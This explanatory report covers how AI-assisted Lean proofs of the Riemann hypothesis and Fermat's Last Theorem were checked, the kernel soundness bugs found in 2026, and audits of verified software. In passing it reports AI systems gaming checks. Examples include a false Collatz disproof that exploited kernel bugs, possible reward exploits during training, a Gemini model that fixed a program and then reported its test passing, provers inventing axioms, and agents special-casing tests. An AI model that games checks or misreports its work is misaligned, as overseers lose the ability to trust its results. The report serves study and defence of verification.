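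With the `--paranoid` option, `comparator` runs the exported proof through several kernels. Four are separate programs called nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Another is a variant of Lean's own kernel. De Moura explains that this variant stops if it detects memory corruption, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer. Authors can export and recheck their own projects with a similar command, `lake check --paranoid`.

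Using several kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a bug they all share. The result also depends on Lean's logic being sound, and on `comparator` and its sandbox working properly. An export that passes every kernel may still prove the wrong theorem, so it also has to be compared with the challenge file.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 20–21 November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It had 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files, called modules. There was no paper to referee. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

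The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Its four findings answer the four questions Buzzard published eight days before the release.

First, the theorem states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Checking this would normally be the slow part, but the theorem uses Mathlib's own definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. The definition requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined but Mathlib has to give it some value. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the definition 16 months before the release, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

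The second finding is that the code compiles. Dozens of people reported success, and they all reproduced the same export file.

The third check is that the code proves the right statement. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools, `comparator` and a similar feature of con-leche, matched its statement to Alpöge's theorem.

The fourth is that the proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several external checkers accepted the export.

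Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of these checks. The version of Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) from 22:05 UTC on the day of the release gives these results:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 | Not given |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 | Not given |
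| nanoda on the export | Accepted | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the export | Accepted | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean on every compiled module | All accepted | About 21:55 | Not given |
| Lean's own kernel on the export | Still running | – | Single thread |

Lean's kernel was slow here because it used only one thread. By the following afternoon, the communities' statement listed it among the checkers that had finished.

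The log covers five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. All five depend on only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and every byte matched. The comparison matters because a tampered copy of Mathlib could define the zeta function differently without changing the theorem's text.

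Some of the checks didn't work at first. The copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, and the newer con-leche in the table then accepted it. The supplied lean4lean couldn't read files from the older version of Lean that the proof used, so Sutherland rebuilt it for that version. Five modules then hit its default step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. None of these failures counted against the proof, because no checker had found a wrong step. But a checker that declines a proof hasn't accepted it either, so a log needs to distinguish declined proofs from accepted ones.

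Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI agent from the same company as the model that helped find the proof. Because the agent's report alone would be weak evidence, Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and a hash of every compiled file, which let other people repeat the checks without Claude.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks on servers at the University of Waterloo, also with Claude Code. Rubinstein started from Alpöge's original archive, compiled every module, listed the axioms, and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda. All four checks passed.

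The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, so the statements of the three theorems about Dirichlet L-functions needed their own audit. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that these statements were new in the release. The site tested them by removing one condition at a time. Two of them would be false without a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros with real part 0. The checkers accepted all five theorems in the same way, but experts had reviewed only the first theorem's statement before the proof existed.

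### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed three months earlier, also has a short statement that is already in Mathlib. Checking it was harder because of how the agents had built the proof and how much memory it needed.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that compiles each theorem separately and assumes the statements of the lemmas it cites. These separate checks could accept two false lemmas whose proofs cite each other. When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved", a Claude agent told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

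Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later they built everything as one Lean project, which rules out circular arguments because Lean doesn't allow circular imports. This build also derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the project's own. The team then ran `comparator` and nanoda, the latter with some published changes to make it faster, and both accepted the proof.

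As an outside check, Buzzard compiled the proof and ran `comparator` successfully on the machine that Anthropic lent him. In his September post on Xena, he reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. By Claude's figures, a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes with 96 cores and about 500 GB of memory. If the work divided perfectly among the cores, an eight-core desktop would need nearly three days, but it would probably run out of memory first, as Buzzard's own machine did.

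Anthropic supplied both the proof and the machine. Nobody has suggested that this affected the result, but a check is more independent when the reviewer controls the hardware. Reviewers without a large server would have to rent one or use a university's.

### Who can afford to repeat the checks

Anyone can run these checks on a small project. Large projects need far more computing resources, but a published export file removes much of the work. Sutherland's export of the Riemann proof is a 7.7 GB download that unpacks to about 62 GB, and it saves reviewers from compiling the 17 million lines. With Lean installed, running `comparator` on it takes roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. The fastest check, with con-leche, needs about 50 GB of memory, which is too much for most laptops but feasible on a large workstation.

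A reader doesn't need to trust whoever made the export. If the export contains a valid proof of the statement in the reader's own challenge file, the theorem is proved, even if the export doesn't match the published source code. The reader does need a trustworthy challenge file, but that file imports only Mathlib, so building it takes much less computation. Sutherland's exported challenge had the same hash as one that another project had published.

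Shortening a proof helps too. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines in 794 modules and the same five statements. By the next day Rubinstein had run it through `comparator --paranoid`, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. The slower kernels probably took most of that time, since con-leche had checked the full version in under four minutes. This run wasn't sandboxed because Rubinstein's cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

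De Moura says that the current way of using external checkers does not scale to the largest developments, and mentions a Lean repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If export files grew in proportion to the number of lines, 50 million lines would take about 180 GB and a billion about 3.6 TB. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on incremental checking, which would recheck only what has changed.

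For most proofs, finding someone to run the checks may be harder than paying for the computing. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day because it settled the most famous open problem in mathematics, but in November the theorems in OpenAI's October release had still not been checked systematically. Authors can make checking easier by publishing the challenge file, the export, its hash and the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that a reader who cares about one theorem can check it without rebuilding the whole project.

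## Judging how reliable the checker is

The software that checked the Riemann and Fermat proofs could also be wrong. The trusted base of a result is everything that must be right for the result to establish the intended claim. For a Lean proof, it includes the statement, the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a program, the runtime (support code that manages the program's memory), any libraries the kernel uses, and the computer.

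In 2026, people found faults in several of these parts. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in one of Lean's low-level routines for handling text, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits came across it while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean also relies on GMP, an outside library, to calculate with very large numbers. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), bugs in older versions of GMP can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and some of Lean's official Linux releases had included one of those versions.

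### Why one bug is enough

A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Such a bug may sit in an obscure corner of the kernel, but its effects reach every theorem:

```
theorem anything (h : False) (P : Prop) : P := h.elim
```

In Lean, `False` is a statement with no proof. The theorem above is valid and turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any claim P. Nobody can use the theorem as long as the kernel is sound. Anyone who gets a proof of `False` past the kernel can then "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

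For many years kernel bugs were a small worry, because an honest author would have to trigger one by accident, and in a way that let a mistaken proof pass. Breitner writes that people had found very few relevant bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. AI was also writing larger proofs, and some people began to wonder whether an agent might look for a bug to exploit instead of proving the theorem.

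A flawed proof is much more likely to get past the checker when someone is searching for one that will. Suppose a flawed proof has a one in a million chance of being accepted because of a kernel bug. Someone who writes one flawed proof can ignore that risk, but someone who tries a million different ones has about a 63% chance that at least one is accepted. A model that can read the kernel's source code should have much better odds, because it doesn't have to guess at random.

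### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

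de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the developers' account. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

The proof had passed two checkers because each had its own bug. The official kernel left out a check on nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. nanoda made that check but left out an unrelated one. nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura describes the kernel's bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

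Two other safeguards would not have helped. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the bug also affected `comparator`, the tool that matches a proof to a separately written statement. The external checker lean4lean had the bug as well, because its code for these data types was translated from the official kernel's. A second checker gives much less protection if its author copied the first.

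Two unrelated bugs in two checkers came to light within about a week of each other, which seems suspicious. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) provide some support for Breitner's hypothesis. They describe another soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix came out three days before Kumar's disproof.

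Nobody seems to have believed the disproof for long. According to a comment accompanying *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find that it cheated. According to the same comment, Kumar used the disproof to help launch a company built around Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote.

### The bug hunt in August

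The developers then looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found several more programming mistakes in the kernel. The developers had fixed all of them by 1 August, and nanoda caught every one.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list 12 changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The other six make the kernel stricter or correct less serious mistakes. Only two of the five soundness bugs affected people who checked their proofs with `comparator`. The other three could be exploited only if malicious code ran alongside the kernel, which `comparator` prevents.

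Using OpenAI's internal models, Selsam soon reported three more ways to prove `False`, and Lean released fixes on 21 August. The table below shows how other checkers handled five of the summer's bugs.

| Where the fault was | Fixed | Found by | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing check on some definitions | 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` unaffected |
| Nested inductive types | 28 July | Kumar, with AI | lean4lean had the same bug, nanoda did not |
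| Stored results of earlier comparisons | 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda caught it |
| The test for whether something is a proposition | 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda was fooled, lean4lean probably not |
| Memory management in Lean's runtime | 21 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected |

None of these bugs is known to have fooled all three of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. But nanoda and lean4lean each missed something, and Kumar's proof shows that an attacker can combine bugs. Using several checkers is therefore safer than looking for the best one.

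According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), only deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs from August. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to someone who compiles only their own code. The developers also added checks that a correct kernel shouldn't need. For example, the kernel now verifies some of the rules it generates, so a check in one place is more likely to catch a future mistake in another.

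Rocq has had such problems too. Red Hat (2026) records a soundness bug in the part of Rocq that checks that recursive functions always finish. When someone exploited the bug, Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions showed nothing unusual, as one would expect, since the command reports what a proof assumes and relies on the kernel to have checked the rest correctly. Rocq 9.2.0 fixes the bug.

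### Should the kernel be smaller?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks systems like Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. In the Machine Logic post that recounts Milner's design, written two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson contrasts them with systems based on set theory or simple type theory, whose kernels contain only a few basic principles. Their developers construct recursive functions and complicated data types from these principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't cause a contradiction. Paulson calls this work "honest toil", Bertrand Russell's phrase for the alternative to simply postulating what one wants.

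Paulson also objects to storing proofs as large files for other programs to check. Milner's design doesn't need these files, and they take up a great deal of memory. Paulson compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. With the Collatz disproof, both the original checker and the independent one failed. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

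De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same episode, arguing that independent checking made the attack harder, even though it didn't stop it, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. He also rejects a suggestion to restrict the custom commands that can send faulty definitions to the kernel, because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. A stored proof makes this possible because another program can check it without running any of the author's code.

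Lean's history supports Paulson's view on the size of kernels. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The Lean 4 kernel added arithmetic with large numbers, nested inductive types and other features, mainly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Several of the bugs from 2026 were also in the handling of inductive types.

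The evidence since Paulson's post favours de Moura on stored proofs. Checking an exported proof in a separate process protected `comparator` users from three of the five soundness bugs in the August list, and nanoda would have stopped most of the others. Paulson's narrower point may still hold, because people and AI systems found these bugs by looking for them. The published accounts don't describe anyone discovering a bug because nanoda rejected a proof that Lean had accepted.

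The two positions are compatible, since a proof assistant can have a small kernel and still export its proofs. Lean's developers are now moving in this direction. In August, Breitner released a tool called lean-inductive-models, which constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for them. This is very close to what Paulson means by honest toil. The tool also caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from the bug in stored comparisons. Separately, the developers have begun to simplify the kernel's logic to make new checkers easier to write.

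### More checkers, and ways to test them

Before 2026, Lean had only a few external checkers. By December there were 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs each one on the same tests. The tests include valid proofs that a checker should accept and faulty ones that it should reject, including the exploit from July. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, the main reason for having so many checkers is that when two independent kernels disagree, at least one has a bug that might otherwise go unnoticed.

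One of the 36 is kiota, which its author wrote from scratch in Rust. It took about 37 minutes to check Mathlib. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists no wrong verdicts and five tests that kiota declined to judge. A clean record is encouraging, but tests can cover only the mistakes somebody has thought of. Carneiro points out that soundness bugs are rare and usually turn up where the developers never considered that anything could go wrong.

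### Proving that a checker is correct

A proof about a checker can cover every possible input. The most ambitious attempt to prove a checker correct is the lean4lean project, which Mario Carneiro has been developing for several years. Lean4lean is a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, and in 2024 it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Lean is designed for both programming and proving, so Carneiro can write the checker and prove theorems about it in the same language.

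The work soon exposed a mistake in the theory behind the checker. In an earlier paper, Carneiro had given proofs that Lean's type theory is consistent and that an expression has essentially only one type. When Carneiro began to formalize these results, the second proof turned out to have an error in a technical lemma, so Carneiro downgraded that result to a conjecture. Consistency can be proved without it, but the correctness of the checker depends on some version of it.

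A later version of *Lean4Lean* includes a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. In July 2026 the proof didn't yet cover inductive types, so it hadn't revealed the bug behind the Collatz disproof. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed it.

On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude to write a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. This would have shown that the checker was right about each proof it accepted, but not that it would always be right. After a few weeks the new version could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. The lean-inductive-models tool came out of this attempt.

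The next project, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers all its runs, instead of justifying every step each time it runs. According to de Moura, Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. By mid-October, 11 weeks after Breitner's first request, con-leche was part of Lean. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, so the additional assurance doesn't make checking slower.

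### What con-leche's theorem states

A checker that accepts a Lean project ends up with a list of definitions, axioms and theorems, which Lean calls an environment. The theorem about con-leche is that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

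The theorem rules out the kind of programming mistake found in the other kernels in 2026. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if the code were perfect. But it has limits a reviewer should know about.

First, the theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, each containing the ones below, and the model needs an enormous set for each level. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) don't guarantee that sets this large exist. con-leche's proof follows a model by Carneiro, whose earlier consistency result adds inaccessible cardinals to ZFC. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that relates a similar type theory to set theory in the same way. Few mathematicians would worry about this assumption,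 and some assumption is unavoidable because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Second, Claude wrote the consistency proof and the official Lean kernel checked it, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Running other checkers on the same proof can reduce this risk. The Kernel Arena has a test file called con-leche that appears to contain con-leche's own Lean code. The checker kiota, which shares no code with the official kernel, accepted that file in under three minutes.

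Third, the theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. Even a program that rejected every proof would satisfy it. So the first copy of con-leche that people tried on the Riemann hypothesis could reject a correct proof without contradicting the theorem. The evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it on Mathlib and other large projects.

con-leche is itself an AI-written program with an AI-written proof, so its theorem needs a statement audit like any other. The audit has to establish that "accepts" refers to the function that the finished program actually runs, and that the definition of a model really does exclude a proof of `False`.

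### What con-ron adds

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled program. A mistake in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the program behave differently from the source code. The August fault in the runtime's memory management shows that this risk is real.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Because con-ron uses Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug would affect both. Running both checkers gives good protection against faults in either compiler.

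The two checkers are not independent in other respects, because con-ron follows the same algorithm and relies on the same consistency theorem. A mistake in that theorem would undermine both. nanoda and lean4lean are useful here because other people designed them. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be complete within a few months of October. That would provide a second correctness proof, for a different design that closely follows the official kernel. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had already finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

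### How likely is a false proof to get through?

To pass all the kernels that now come with Lean, a false proof would have to be accepted by the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The last two would both accept it only if there were a mistake in their shared theory or separate faults in the two compiled programs. An attacker might do better to target something all the checkers share, such as the hardware or the program that exports the proof.

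Breitner has seen no unprompted attack by an AI agent, only publicity stunts that people made to look like one. This is reassuring, but it is one expert's experience, and a successful attack might not be noticed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that some of the bugs OpenAI reported were found when a model in training exploited them to earn a reward, rather than in a deliberate search. Nobody has said publicly whether that happened.

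Max has bet Thomas, his co-author on the post, $256 that by about September 2027, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes `comparator` and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, expects more soundness bugs but thinks the experts would catch such a proof sooner, because they can examine the exported file in many different ways. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

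Max would also win if the flaw were a subtle mistake in the statement. That seems the more likely way for a bad result to last. The kernel bugs of 2026 took deliberate effort to exploit, while unfaithful statements often arise by accident. The developers also fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. A reviewer with a few hours to spend on a proof should therefore run the latest versions of several checkers in the background and spend the time reading the statement.

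## Specifying and reviewing verified software

A reviewer of verified software has to read the specification, often with nothing to compare it with. The meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem has not changed in almost four centuries, and Mathlib contains an agreed formal statement of it. By contrast, someone who orders a booking system has at most a requirements document, which is probably incomplete and will change. Lahiri (2024) points out that no algorithm can confirm that a specification matches what the user wanted.

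Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, write that software is easier to specify when an authoritative document defines what the program should do, a stable interface limits what it has to handle, or an existing program provides a reference. Cryptography often has all three, which is probably why so many verified programs are cryptographic. The ten-step workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) also starts from a fixed source, an algorithm from the scientific literature. Claude Code writes the specification, program and proof, and the workflow adds testing and human review.

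### What a sorting specification leaves out

Nearly everyone agrees on what a sorting program should do, yet it is easy to specify one badly. A first attempt might require only that the output be in increasing order. This Lean program meets that specification:

```
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
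```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no item in the output is larger than a later one, which is true because the output is empty. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to show how little a successful proof can mean.

The specification also has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input:

```
def SortSpec (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
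  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs

example : ¬ SortSpec emptySort := fun h => by
  have := (h [1]).2.length_eq
  simp [emptySort] at this
```

`Perm` is short for permutation. The last three lines prove that `emptySort` fails the new specification, because it turns the one-item list [1] into an empty list. If the specification required only that the same numbers appear in the input and the output, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. `Perm` rules this out because it requires each number to appear the same number of times in both lists.

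`SortSpec` determines the output completely for lists of numbers, but it would not for bookings sorted by date, because two bookings on the same day could come out in either order.

`SortSpec` also leaves out running time and memory. A program could try every rearrangement of the input until it found one in order, and Lean would accept a proof that it meets the specification. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so sorting them this way could take up to 77 years at a billion rearrangements per second. Whether such an omission matters depends on how people will use the program, so the reviewer needs to understand the intended use as well as be able to read Lean.

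### Getting the program into the proof assistant

Proving something about an existing program requires either translating it into the proof assistant's language with a tool or rewriting it in that language.

Microsoft uses translation for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers write the code in Rust, two programs called Charon and Aeneas translate it into Lean, and AI agents write most of the proofs. For example, one small function finds the remainder when x is divided by 3329, using multiplication and a shift because these are faster than division. The theorem about it guarantees that if x is less than 2 × 3329, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. It guarantees nothing about larger values of x, so somebody has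 to check that the rest of the program always meets this precondition.

The project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to 1. People don't need to read most of the Lean, but they do need to trust the two translation programs and a set of axioms that describe special processor instructions and parts of Rust's standard library. Aeneas can't translate some features of Rust, including raw pointers and concurrency, so someone has to model by hand any function that uses them.

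A translator can also change what a program does. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, which translates Rust into the proof language F\*, and identifies three kinds of gap between the original and the translation. The problem is the same whether a person or an AI writes the proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates the code with either hax or Aeneas and uses commercial AI provers to write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks those proofs but not the translation.

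Rewriting the program avoids the translator, but the new version may differ from the old one. An AI system may replace a complicated program with a simpler version and prove that version correct, missing bugs in the complicated parts it left out. An early version of Gemini did something similar when asked only to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. It first corrected the program, then reported that the test passed.

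Running the rewritten version instead of the original closes this gap. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura distinguishes reasoning about programs written in Lean from verifying other code. Lean programs still depend on the language's compiler and runtime.

### Testing the model against the program

When the model and the program are separate, developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, which is known as differential testing. Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, has a production version in Rust and a model in Lean. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a conference talk, reports that Cedar's developers compare the two on about 100 million random tests every night. A difference means at least one version is wrong. Researchers used the same approach for GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a network. They used both hand-written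 and randomly generated tests to compare the Go implementation with a formal model.

Even 100 million tests a night cover very little. Trying every value of a single 64-bit number at that rate would take about 500 million years. The tests therefore have to focus on inputs likely to expose a difference and keep changing.

An audit by Fountoulakis and colleagues shows that programs can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. In the summer of 2026, programmers, some of them using coding agents, competed to write the fastest routine for a standard matrix calculation. None of the routines came with a proof. The five leading entries passed every accuracy check, on a total of 34 test cases. The auditors then ran them on 1,050 more cases from the competition's own generator. Each entry failed at least three cases, and two failed about a third, while the competition's standard routine passed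 them all. Four of the five entries contained special code for the kinds of matrix that the generator produced. An AI agent that can see the tests may write a program that works only on them.

### Two bugs in a verified compression library

lean-zip is an implementation of the zlib compression format that runs as Lean code. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO developed it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

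*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would suggest the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which run code on huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two bugs that its proofs didn't cover.

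The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of each item inside it, and lean-zip tried to set aside that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program handles such a file without crashing.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug, and it could affect programs unrelated to lean-zip.

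The main theorem applies only to data compressed by lean-zip, while an attacker would send a file made some other way. The theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so by itself it doesn't establish that lean-zip compresses anything. Part of the evidence that it does comes from ordinary testing. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, the program passed zlib's test suite. The slides also give a newer version of the theorem, in which the caller sets a maximum output size.

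The post compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. In both cases, the proofs seem to have worked well where people applied them.

### Audits of verified cryptography

Specifications can also be wrong, and so can claims that a proof exists. Both problems were part of a 2026 dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. One of the nine mixed up the order of bytes on some machines and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter wrap around to zero, so the program reused numbers that must be unique for the encryption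 to be secure.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on 12 February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's consultancy, replied the same day with three examples in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026).

The simplest is in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step multiplies a whole number y by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round with whole-number division, one adds half the divisor before dividing:

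correct: ⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋  libcrux specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The number 1664 is correct for dividing by 3329, as the function just above does, and someone apparently copied it from there. When d is 1 and y is 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832. The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software considers, not for all five as it writes. For the fifth, d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, so a test with only a few inputs could have missed the error there.

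The Rust program used the correct formula, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed. But the project's build settings made F\* accept that proof without checking it, much as Lean accepts a `sorry`. They did the same for a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The project's documentation listed both parts as verified.

Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "verified code" means only the Rust that people run. None of the three examples made that code give a wrong answer, and *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports about 10 million test runs in which libcrux agreed with other ML-KEM libraries. But a proof that nobody has run is no evidence that the code is correct, and users had no easy way to tell which proofs had not been run. Both sides had an interest in the argument, since Symbolic Software sells security work and Bhargavan had written the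 faulty specification, but anyone can check the arithmetic and the build settings.

Cryspen has since promised clearer documentation, and its *Security Policy* commits it to a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed a good deal in how they documented the scope of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs routinely. *Understanding Formal Verification*, a 2026 ICMC talk, gives another example from mlkem-native, which Amazon's library uses. The verification method that mlkem-native's developers chose missed certain integer overflows.

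AI provers can leave similar holes. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an early version of a system that reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for a widely used library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented and another 5 broke other parts of the project. At that stage, the prompt contained rules against cheating, but no program enforced them.

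HACL\*, an older library that Bhargavan worked on, gives some idea of how common each kind of fault is. It contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. According to Bhargavan, in nine years of use the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up about 1% of the total.

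Specification errors can be much more serious than the ones in libcrux. A zero-knowledge protocol lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that proves it. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examines a program that implements such a protocol and came with machine-checked security proofs. The paper describes one attack that makes an honest user accept false statements and another that lets a user recover the secret. Pereira had co-written the original work.

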